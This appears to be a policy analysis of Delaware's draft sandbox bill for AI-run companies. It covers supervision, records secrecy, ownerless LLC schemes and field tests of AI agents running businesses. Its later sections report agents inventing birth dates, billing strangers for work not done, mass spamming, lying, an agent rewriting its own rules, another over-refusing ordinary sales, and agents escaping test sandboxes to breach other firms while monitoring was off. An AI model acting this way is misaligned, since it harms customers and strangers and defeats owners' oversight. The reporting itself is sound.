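The Secretary could suspend or revoke Harbor Software's place in the trial immediately and order Harbor Code to dissolve. She would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a violation had happened or was about to happen. The grounds for action include crimes, unfair or deceptive practices, activities outside the approved application and anything "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents", which could cover almost any serious problem.

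Chapter 80 lets the Secretary close an AIC without a court order. Chapter 81 requires a court order when the state wants to close an AIC, but it is subject to Chapter 80. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez described a weaker power, which was to ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC.

However, section 8009(e) refers to what "the sandbox participant" has done, and the participant is the owner, not the AIC or its AI agent. Suppose the agent began threatening practices that paid late, without Joan's knowledge. Harbor Software could argue that it had not engaged in that conduct. The Secretary could reply that continuing to offer the service was harmful to residents, and she would probably win. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding "or the AIC" to the clause.

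If the Secretary issued an order, the owner would have to turn off the software, so the application must describe emergency measures for stopping the agent. Stopping it could also harm customers. If 40 practices relied on Harbor Code for their appointments, they would need another system the same day. The application must therefore explain how the owner would meet or transfer its obligations to customers.

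Harbor Software could appeal a suspension to the Sandbox Committee, which the Secretary chairs. The draft does not bar her from voting on appeals against her own decisions. If she and her two appointees voted to uphold the suspension, Harbor Software would need six of the other seven votes.

### The Secretary's several jobs

The Secretary, Patibanda-Sanchez, would be involved in almost every stage of the trial. She has promoted the plan to AI companies and wants a permanent law if the trial goes well. She would recommend which companies to admit, set their minimum capital, monitor them and decide whether to suspend them. She could also make emergency rules lasting 60 days without the committee's approval. At the end, she would chair the committee that reports to the legislature on whether the program worked.

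These jobs could conflict. If an AIC caused a serious accident, suspending it might be right but would also bring bad publicity to a law the Secretary hoped to make permanent. Her department's income is a smaller concern, because the application fees that went into the Secretary of State's Transfer Account could only cover costs.

Norm Ai's part in the plan makes the conflict harder to judge from outside. WHYY public radio reported on 30 September 2026 that the Department of State declined to say whether the state was paying the company or what written agreements they had (*Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*).

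The arrangement has advantages. The Secretary's office already registers companies and collects their taxes, so it has the staff and the records. The Attorney General could act as a check, because she does not answer to the governor and could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that the Secretary had not acted against. But she would have voted on whether to admit that AIC. If appeals went to a judge and someone outside the department wrote the final report, the worst of the conflict would be removed without creating a new agency.

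### What outsiders could see

Section 8011 exempts the records that companies submit from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. If a journalist asked for Harbor Code's application, its list of risks or its report on a data leak, officials could refuse. Committee members and the four legislators who sat with them would have to keep the records confidential. The legislators could not describe an alarming report to colleagues who were about to vote on a permanent law.

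The exemption would not cover an AIC's certificate of formation, which would be public. The committee's approval order, which must name each law it has waived, would probably be public too, because the exemption applies to companies' records, not the committee's decisions. But the draft does not require the committee to publish its orders, so someone would have to know to ask for them. Delaware's open-meetings law would apply to the committee, but it lets public bodies close a meeting to discuss non-public records.

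Delaware's records law already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the draft would mainly add protection for other material, such as a plain account of what went wrong. There is a good reason for some secrecy, since a company will report a near miss more readily if its competitors cannot read the report. But the added secrecy fits poorly with the state's description of the program. Meyer promised in 2025 that it would prioritize "transparency, public trust, and thoughtful oversight", and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that its purpose was to try out business by AI agents "in daylight".

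Legislators may reconsider the records law itself before they vote on the AIC. A leading Democrat in the state Senate wants broad reforms to that law (Baker, 2026, *Top Delaware Senate Democrat calls for reforms to state's transparency law*).

Section 8011 also lists who may receive a company's records: state and federal agencies, foreign regulators, grand juries with a subpoena, and the state's auditor or inspector general. It does not list Congress, and a congressional committee is not normally considered a federal agency. So if Comer's successor asked for Harbor Code's adverse-event reports in 2028, Delaware officials could cite the statute to justify declining. The committee might get copies from a federal agency that already had them. A valid subpoena would be harder to resist, because a state confidentiality law cannot override federal law.

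### What the courts could review

Section 8004 exempts the sandbox's rules and decisions from court review under the Administrative Procedures Act, and under § 8006(h) decisions on applications are not "otherwise appealable". A start-up that lost its place to a better-connected rival could not appeal, nor could accountants who believed that the committee had waived a licensing rule recklessly.

Courts would probably keep some power to review the state's decisions. A company could still argue that a decision violated the Constitution, and Delaware's Superior Court can sometimes correct serious legal errors when no appeal is available. These cases are hard to win, and a judge would not usually reconsider whether an AI agent was safe.

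The lack of review makes the most sense for admissions, because the trial is short, a lawsuit could use up most of it, and nobody has a right to a place. It is harder to defend for revocations, since by then the company may have spent heavily and taken on customers. The lack of review also removes a protection for the public, because a court could not use the Administrative Procedures Act to correct a committee that had become too friendly with the companies it supervised.

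### The case for a trial

In Spotlight Delaware's account of the June 2026 meeting, Patibanda-Sanchez said a test was meant to avoid launching AICs without "knowing what's going to happen". She and Nay also argue that a ban would be unlikely to succeed. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this", given how many companies choose Delaware.

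Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told the station that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout from companies run by AI. This is too harsh on Chapter 80's admission rules, which make applicants plan for failure and give agencies a real veto. It is a fair criticism of what happens after admission, because the draft does not define an adverse event, require inspections or set aside money for people an AIC harms. The committee could fill some of these gaps through its rules, but legislators would vote before seeing them.

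### When the program would end

The Innovation Attorney describes the sandbox as capped at 30 months, after which the General Assembly would decide whether to make the AIC permanent. Under the draft, the whole Act also expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The 30 months begin when the program starts, which the Secretary could delay for up to six months after enactment.

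Suppose the governor signed the bill on 1 July 2027. The dates would depend on how soon the program started.

| Event | Program starts at once | Program starts after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the program | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Last day to begin a full 24-month test | 1 January 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
| End of the program | 1 January 2030 | 1 July 2030 |
| Expiry of the Act | 1 July 2030 | 1 July 2030 |
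| Latest date for the final report, if a test runs to the end | 1 July 2030 | 1 January 2031 |

Only companies that registered in the program's first six months could run a full 24-month test. The schedule also leaves the committee no time to appoint members or write rules. The final report would be due by the day the Act expired only if the program started on the day the governor signed the bill, and each month of preparation would push the deadline a month past that expiry. With a six-month delay, the legislature would have to decide whether to extend the Act before the last tests had ended, and the committee responsible for the report might no longer exist when it was due.

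Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the program would leave the General Assembly "a full record for deciding how to legislate". Interim reports could help, but they are optional, and legislators would have no general right to see the companies' records.

It is also unclear what would happen to the companies. At the end of its test, Harbor Software would have to stop offering the booking system, wind down the test within 60 days, and meet any continuing duties to its customers or find someone else to do so. But § 8009 does not require Harbor Software to dissolve Harbor Code when a test ends normally. Section 81-203 gives an AIC "perpetual duration", subject to other state law, so Harbor Code could still exist, with money and contracts, when the law that created it expired.

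A judge would probably treat Harbor Code as dissolved and have someone pay its debts and return what was left to Harbor Software. The draft has rules for this, including one that can give claimants three years to sue after a dissolved AIC publishes a notice, but they would expire with the rest of the Act. Delaware law generally preserves liabilities that arose under a repealed statute, and a court would probably treat an expired one the same way. It is less certain that Harbor Software would still be protected from Harbor Code's debts if a patient discovered a theft in 2031.

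The rules on records would expire as well. Owners must keep the records of a test for two years after leaving the program, but if Harbor Software left in June 2030, that duty might last only a few weeks. The exemption from the Freedom of Information Act would expire too, so a journalist could then request the companies' reports and argue that only the ordinary exemptions applied. The legislature could prevent most of these problems by keeping Chapter 81 in force for any AIC that had not finished winding up, and by setting a separate end date for the rules on records.

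## What company law already allows without the new entity

Supporters of the AIC say that companies run by AI are coming whatever Delaware does, so legislators should compare the plan with present law. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez rely on *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023), an essay in *Science* that they say found no clear legal bar in several states to a company run by an AI agent with no person in charge. The claim is correct for a company that has a human owner and lets software make its decisions. It is much less certain for a company with no owner, which legal scholars have argued about since 2014.

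### An ordinary LLC that uses an AI agent

Joan does not need an AIC to let her coding agent run a business. She could give it Harbor Software's email account and bank login and tell it to find customers, set prices and sign contracts. She would still be in charge of the LLC on paper.

Delaware's LLC statute lets owners and managers delegate their powers to other "persons", a term that does not include software, so the law would treat the agent as a tool that Joan uses. Contracts the agent makes would still bind the company. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Delaware and nearly every other state have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed it.

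If the agent's faulty update exposed dental patients' records, the patients could sue Harbor Software, just as they could if any of its other tools had caused the harm. Under the usual LLC rules, Joan would normally be liable for her own carelessness but not for the company's debts. The patients could not rely on the draft bill's presumptions about what the agent knew and intended, and Harbor Software would not have to keep a minimum amount of cash.

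If the bill passed, owners could still choose an LLC and avoid the AIC's capital rules, activity log and state supervision. This weakens Comer's concern about bad actors, who would find an LLC easier to use. It also weakens the supporters' case, because the state would supervise only the businesses that volunteered for the trial.

### A company with no members

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that an LLC with no members could be a legal home for software that earns and spends its own money. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, restated the method five years later. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps, which Joan could follow like this:

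1. Joan forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as the software decides, within any limits she writes.
3. She transfers the server and the rights in the software to the LLC.
4. She leaves the LLC, and nobody replaces her.

The LLC, not the software, would be the legal person. Because the LLC's own rules would require it to follow the software, the software could buy a building or hire a lawyer through the LLC. The software could be as simple as a program that brokers online storage, one of Bayern's examples. The state could still regulate or sue the company, but nobody inside the company could overrule the software.

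The first three steps are fairly ordinary, and the main dispute is about the fourth. *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) argued that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. In Bayern's account, Scherer relied heavily on definitions. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company with no members would no longer be an LLC. The same statute calls a manager "him or her", which Scherer took as a sign that legislators expected people to be in control. Scherer also argued that judges would reject a literal reading that led to an absurd result.

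Bayern replied that a definition cannot override the rules that follow it, and that New York's rules allow an LLC to exist temporarily without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC that has no members yet and sets no default deadline for adding one. The pronouns are weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

Bayern answered the charge of absurdity by imagining a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot runs the company and go to court. Bayern asked whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money, and which of the neighbors' legal rights the LLC had violated.

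The example gives a judge good reasons to uphold the sale, but the judge could do so and still order the company to sell the house and close. The example also assumes that the robot has harmed nobody. A buyer it had cheated would have a right to sue and a strong reason to challenge the company's structure.

### Whether the method works in Delaware

Bayern relied mainly on a model LLC statute that several states have copied. It lets an LLC go 90 days without members, and in Bayern's reading, the operating agreement can extend that period. Delaware wrote its own statute, and three of its sections affect Joan's plan.

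Section 18-603 generally stops a member from resigning unless the operating agreement permits it, so Joan would have to write her exit into the agreement. Section 18-101 defines a Delaware LLC as having one or more members, which gives Scherer's argument some support. Section 18-801 dissolves an LLC that has no members unless someone joins within 90 days or another period the agreement sets.

Rules of this kind are meant for cases such as the death of a sole owner. Iowa's version, quoted in the law firm Farrell Fritz's article *Trouble Down on the Farm*, gives the dead owner's representative 90 days to choose a new member who agrees to join.

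Joan could write a 500-year period into her agreement, because § 18-801 sets no maximum. But the company survives under that section only if a new member joins, and the section then backdates the membership to when the last member left. A judge could easily conclude that the period is for finding a successor, and that an agreement designed to prevent a successor from joining does not qualify. The four-step method is therefore doubtful in Delaware, and probably weaker there than in Virginia.

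Losing that argument might not end the company quickly. Dissolution starts a period of winding up, in which the company pays its debts and sells its property, and Bayern points out that this can take years. The LLC could still own property and go to court during that time.

A person could avoid § 18-801, the rule on LLCs without members, by making two LLCs members of each other and then leaving both. Each LLC would always have a member, so the rule would never apply. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) notes that Delaware's statute allows one company to be a member of another. Bayern adds that corporation statutes stop a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, but LLC statutes typically have no such ban.

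Another of Bayern's methods keeps human members but makes them powerless. Joan could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 votes for any change. She could then pay 20 of them to promise always to vote no, so no change could get more than 980 votes. Bayern (2019) asked in a post on an Oxford University law blog whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

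To test whether a corporation could also do without human managers, Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, formed the BA 230 Corporation in Delaware. Its certificate stated that it had no board of directors and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. The Secretary of State's office accepted the filing. The law-review article *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues instead that company law requires a corporation's managers to be natural persons.

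The test is limited evidence because the office accepts filings without deciding whether a court would uphold them. LoPucki's better evidence is the statute, which requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the certificate or elsewhere in the law. This exception supports the claim that a company can be the manager, but it doesn't establish that software could control the managing company with no human involved.

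Someone could therefore probably set up an ownerless company in Delaware, most likely with two LLCs, although a court might refuse to respect the arrangement. Few business owners would want one, because an owner like Joan would have to give up both the profits and her power to stop the agent. Bayern suggests that one could be used for a fund that automatically awards grants to people who produce mathematical proofs. An ownerless company might also appeal to someone who wanted to start a harmful business and then distance themselves from it.

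### Whether ownerless companies would suit criminals

*Algorithmic Entities* is the fullest scholarly account of the worry about bad actors. LoPucki uses the term for companies that no human controls, and argues that their greatest advantage over other companies would be in crime. Software can already receive stolen digital money, but it can't easily open a bank account or buy property. A company would give it a legal identity with which to do both.

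LoPucki expects such companies to be more dangerous than criminals who use AI. A human accomplice might refuse to hurt someone, while software would have no scruples unless a programmer had supplied them. Police can't threaten a program with prison. The software could also copy itself and form a new company for each copy. If a program had a company in each of ten places, and each government had a 90% chance of banning these companies, an average of one would survive. If the governments decided independently, the chance that at least one would survive is about 65%.

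Bayern argued that ownerless companies add little risk, because software can already do the same things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki's point about prison answers this well, but it applies only after the founder has left. Someone must still build the software, fund it and choose its goals, and if prosecutors can identify that person, they can charge him or her with the resulting crimes.

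Identifying them may be hard. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the researcher J. C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to form a company for a fictitious consulting business. Seventeen were willing to without independently confirming his identity. A Nevada company he obtained this way opened an online account with one of the five largest American banks, using a scan of a driver's license with an old address. LoPucki also cites a larger study by Baradaran and colleagues, in which Delaware firms were the least likely in the United States to ask for the identification that international standards require.

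LoPucki doubted that Congress would make companies disclose their owners. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring them to, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

An AIC would be a poor tool for these criminals because it would have to name its owner publicly and explain its plans to a committee that includes the Attorney General. An ordinary LLC has to do neither. Comer's concern about bad actors therefore applies more to Delaware's existing company law than to the AIC plan.

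LoPucki's argument about competition between states applies more directly to the AIC. Founders can choose any state's law, so a state that adds restrictions loses fees to states that don't. LoPucki concludes that this competition leads to no meaningful regulation. If Delaware made the AIC permanent and it became popular, another state could offer a similar company without the cash test or the log. Delaware would then have to relax its own rules or lose business.

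To prevent ownerless companies, LoPucki would require safety features in advanced AI, ban software from controlling companies, make every company reveal its owners and have governments trace international payments as they happen. LoPucki did not expect these changes to come in time, because many other users of anonymous companies would resist them.

### The case for giving AI a legal form

Gervais and Nay also expected companies without human direction, but they were more hopeful about them. They argued that the legal system may be readier for AI agents than many people believe, and that wrapping AI "in legal form" could reduce harmful behavior by giving injured people an entity to sue. They also proposed building legal rules into AI agents and training other AI systems to check compliance, which is close to what Nay's company now sells. *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon*, a summary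 from Vanderbilt Law School, part of Gervais's university, refers to zero-member LLCs as already legal, which is too confident given Scherer's objections and Delaware's § 18-801.

Being able to sue a company is useful only if the company can pay or if the threat of a lawsuit changes what it does. An ownerless LLC might have no money, and it would have no owner who feared losing any. Delaware's design partly addresses this problem by requiring an AIC to have both an owner and some capital, which makes it safer than the ownerless companies that made the essay's question seem urgent.

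Arbel and coauthors (2026) propose the "A-corp", which is closer to the AIC. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it, so that every action could be traced to a human owner. The A-corp would also own the computing power its AI systems needed. Arbel and coauthors expect these systems to share control only with others that have the same goals, so that each company would eventually behave like a single actor that responds to the threat of liability. This depends on AI systems recognizing which others share their goals and caring about the company's resources. The AIC relies on neither assumption, because its owner chooses the agent and has money at risk.

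### Companies governed by blockchain software

Several states already have laws recognizing companies that blockchain software helps govern. Wyoming passed its law in 2021, Tennessee in 2022 and Utah in 2023. These companies usually have many members, who vote with digital tokens, and a program called a smart contract carries out the result. For example, 200 members might vote on whether to lend $50,000 from a shared fund, and the program would send the money if more than half agreed.

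Wyoming's original law let founders put a smart contract in charge of a company by describing the company as "algorithmically managed". It required that the smart contract could be updated, so that people could correct it. An AI agent is harder to predict than a smart contract, because members can read a smart contract's rule before they join, but nobody can list in advance every contract that Joan's agent might sign.

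According to Quinn, Delaware's plan stands out because it would specifically allow AI agents to be managers. The difference may be smaller in practice, since programmers could write a smart contract that sends queries to an AI model and acts on its output. It is unclear whether a court would regard the model as part of the company's lawful management.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who could overrule the software | Required capital | Main legal doubt |
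|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC that uses an AI agent | A person or company | The owner | None | When the owner is personally at fault |
| LLC with no members | None | Nobody inside the company | None | Delaware may treat it as dissolved |
| Two LLCs that own each other | Each other | Nobody inside either company | None | A court may refuse to respect the arrangement |
| Blockchain company | Usually many token holders | The members, by changing the software | None | Whether the software may defer to an AI model |
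| AIC | One named company during the trial | The owner, by replacing the agent | The minimum capital amount | How much the owner must pay after an accident |

### Laws and bills on the legal status of AI

Other states have passed laws to deny AI a legal status of its own. Forrest and Caravello describe three such laws in *The Personhood Predicament*, a June 2026 podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss. Idaho passed one in 2022 that also covers animals and natural features. Utah passed one in 2024, and in 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software and machines from its general definition of a person.

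Utah and Tennessee therefore recognize companies that software helps to govern while denying that software can be a person. These positions are consistent because the company is the legal person. For the same reason, their bans on AI personhood would probably not stop an AIC from doing business there. Forrest herself noted that a company whose only asset was an AI model might let the AI act through it.

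An Ohio bill, HB 469, would close much of that gap. It would bar AI from owning property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. The owner or user who directed the AI would be responsible for any harm it caused. The bill had stalled in committee by June 2026, according to Forrest and Caravello, who mention a similar effort in Missouri. Even if it passed, Ohio courts might still apply Delaware law to decide who may manage a Delaware company, unless Ohio's legislature told them not to.

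These laws are some evidence against LoPucki's prediction that competition would stop states from restricting AI. But the three that passed required those states to give up very little, because they don't affect ordinary companies. The Ohio bill, which would have restricted who can run a company, made no progress.

President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's congress a bill on AI-run companies in late May 2026, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). Milei argued in the Financial Times that such companies would be useful only if the law limited liability for them. In a reply, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal status could give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems.

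Argentina's bill is more cautious than the argument for it. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (Lopez, 2026) also notes that a human must be in charge. Critics still expect owners to escape responsibility. In ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), experts call the bill an unprecedented leap into the void.

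Argentina's rule on the promoter would be better for an injured person than Delaware's liability shield, provided the promoter had money. If an AI-run company in Argentina owed $5 million and held $400,000, its creditors could pursue the promoter for the remaining $4.6 million.

### Whether a ban would push companies offshore

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that prohibition would fail and that, without an accountable home in the United States, business run by AI agents would "migrate offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure". Bayern made a similar point about prohibition in Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), saying that ownerless companies would be very hard to prevent because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to build one. LoPucki agrees that a ban in one place would have little effect, but sees the ease of moving as the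 danger and wants governments to make moving harder.

Delaware can decline to create the AIC without prohibiting anything, so the second part does not follow. Joan could keep running her agent through Harbor Software, with limited liability, an American bank account and customers nearby. If she moved to Argentina under its draft law, someone would have to accept unlimited liability. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez name no company that has left or threatened to leave.

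The offshore argument is stronger against an actual ban, such as a federal version of Ohio's bill. Some firms would move their registration abroad, and others would keep a nominal human manager who approved whatever the agent proposed. But a foreign company that served American customers would still be subject to American consumer and injury law, and courts could reach any money it kept in the United States. A ban could also cover banks and payment companies, which would find it harder to leave than a software business would.

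The AIC's disclosure rules would deter anyone who wanted to stay hidden, but the new entity might attract a firm that wants legal certainty about its agent's authority and the owner's liability. Such a firm could get much of that certainty from a shorter law that settled those questions for ordinary LLCs.

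## How AI agents have performed when put in charge of a business

Comer asked Delaware for any safety assessments it had made. Several firms have already tested AI agents by giving them real money and a business to run. Their results help in judging the draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, which assumes that an agent will keep to its company's stated purpose and that the owner can switch it off. Most of the agents have lost money. Those running shops made mostly small mistakes, and staff caught many of them, but agents with looser instructions have billed and spammed strangers.

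### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The latest test began on 30 November 2026 and lasted 77 hours. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that runs real businesses with AI agents, had three leading models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, email and web hosting. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours and make refunds easy, and they could not send sales messages to strangers.

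All 15 businesses lost money, as the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra won without selling anything.

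Fable came closer to a working business than its losses suggest. It turned 1.7% of ad clicks into sales, while businesses run by people typically manage about 4%. At 4% and the same average price, its revenue would have been about $1,640. If the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, its five businesses would have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013.

Astra followed its rules too strictly. It applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, and it refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. An owner could probably hold such an agent to a stated purpose, but might struggle to get it to sign contracts. Section 81-301 of the draft would at least settle whether the agent had the authority to sign them.

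Neon needed less help from people, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". The two models worked under the same rules, so an AIC's honesty could depend on which model its owner picked. Someone reading the activity log might not notice the problem, because an invented birth date looks like any other date unless someone checks it.

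### Andon Market

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop that Quinn used to introduce the AIC, opened in April 2026. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, explains that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by email and phone.

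People still do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, so no worker's income depends on Luna alone.

Luna's shop had problems in its first weeks. A reporter found no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After 13 days, *On Running a Real Business*, an archived post attributed to Luna, reported that revenue was growing and that the shop had made deals with local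 artists and started a book club.

The founders were right. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop was using up about $8,000 a month. At that rate the rest would last less than eight months, and the lease had more than two years left. Some of the $40,000 must have gone on setup, so the money may last longer. If the shop were an AIC, its owner would have to add money whenever it failed the draft's financial tests.

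Luna's most relevant failure for Delaware was losing track of an attendance policy it had written. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but for months Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the worker.

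An AIC's stated purpose is also a written rule, which an agent would have to apply for up to 24 months during the trial. If Joan's agent lost track of Harbor Code's purpose as Luna lost track of its policy, it might accept the payroll work without intending to break the rule. The problem at Andon Market was simple to fix, but only after someone noticed it.

The shop also shows how an agent's log could be misleading. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. A log would record a sensible request, but the clerk knew the object wasn't a coaster. He sometimes ignored Luna's other requests to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. He called Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but also said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist.

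### A café and three online businesses

Andon Labs has a second agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days Mona costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

Mona, an AI agent running a café in Stockholm, bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering, although the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of what followed. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff began displaying its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

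Google's Gemini lost $6,000 managing the café before the owner, Andon Labs, replaced it with an OpenAI model, according to *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML. The draft would give an AIC's owner 30 days to replace its AI manager. That is fairly easy in a café where people make the coffee, but it would be harder in a software company where the agent had written all the code and answered all the customers.

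The best commercial result comes from Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up that bought three small online businesses and put a network of AI agents called Steve in charge. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%. Another is still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it, and the third is too new to judge. Skyfall supplied the figures, which are for revenue, not profit, so the first business could still be losing money.

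Steve also had a problem that the draft does not account for. During a website update, two agents kept passing a task back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a third agent would settle such disagreements. If Steve had managed an AIC, this change could have made the summary of its structure required by § 81-205 inaccurate without the owner doing anything.

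### Agents told to make as much money as possible

Bottleneck Labs, which tests AI agents on real computers, gave its agents much more freedom in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026). Seven leading models each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". After 72 hours they had earned nothing, sent 2,797 spam emails and spent about $360 on purchases. Running the models had cost about $2,800.

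The most serious conduct came from Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model. Email providers blocked it for sending too many messages, so it began sending invoices instead, and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one user complained publicly. Another model, Muse, did nothing for more than 40 hours straight. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the accounts.

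This was the company's second attempt. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an OpenAI model spent 24 hours trying to promote a phone app. The app gained five users but earned no revenue, and the experiment lost $447. Bottleneck Labs reported that this model also lied and sent spam.

A stated purpose would have done little to stop Qwen, because a company formed to sell consulting services could send invoices, and nothing in its stated purpose would separate real ones from false ones. The draft's rule on willful lawbreaking would be more useful, since it covers owners who should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. After these results, an owner who gave an agent the same instruction would find it hard to claim that the agent's conduct was unexpected.

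Most people would count a false invoice as an adverse event that the owner must report, but it is less clear whether 780 unwanted emails would count. Bottleneck Labs was watching for bad behavior and published what it found, whereas an AIC's owner might learn of the emails from an angry forum post, like any member of the public.

In the December test, Andon Labs' agents had a rule against contacting strangers, and all 12 of their sales came through Google advertisements. Clear limits may therefore help a good deal, although the two companies also tested different models.

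### Vending machines and simulations

Anthropic and Andon Labs started with vending machines. In one experiment, an agent ordered stock and set prices for a machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal (Slashdot, December 2025). Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the staff quickly manipulated the agent into giving away everything it had. If that agent had managed an AIC, those deals might have bound the company.

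Fortune (2026) describes lead agents that act as chief executives of shops and cafés, with other agents handling purchasing, customers and deliveries. When one café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

Simulations let researchers repeat a test many times at little cost. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the average bank balance over five attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model must manage stock and prices, pay daily fees and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it.

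In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the simulation with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made. That model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the December test with real customers, so a high score in a simulation is weak evidence that a model can run a real business.

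Another weakness of simulations is that models sometimes recognize them and may then behave differently. Tests in real shops avoid this problem, but nobody can rerun the same week with the same customers. ZenML reports that Andon Labs now copies real businesses into simulations to get some of the advantages of both. Delaware's Sandbox Committee could require such a test before admitting a company.

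### Break-ins at other companies

The shops' worst mistakes cost their owner money. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more serious incidents, in which their agents left their test environments during cybersecurity testing and broke into other companies' networks.

The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and that Anthropic's agents reportedly got into three firms. Independent testers have traced three breaches to a single testing vendor, so the test setup may have been partly to blame.

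The agents got past the technical limits of a test environment. An AIC's stated purpose is only a written limit, so Joan couldn't rely on it alone to keep her agent within Harbor Code's purpose. She would also have to restrict which systems the agent could reach, and even that might fail.

The off switch that an AIC's owner must have would help only if somebody was monitoring its agents. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that monitoring systems were off during earlier OpenAI tests. If a leading AI company can fail to monitor its own agents, a small firm could too. The duty to report adverse events also depends on monitoring, because an owner cannot report a break-in it has not noticed.

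Twenty-nine House Democrats asked OpenAI in a letter how it had monitored its agents and whether any had evaded its safety controls. Delaware's Sandbox Committee could ask applicants the same questions.

Neither company was using its agents to run an ordinary business at the time, so the breaches are weak evidence of how often an agent selling booking systems would do the same.

### What a small shop can't show about a large firm

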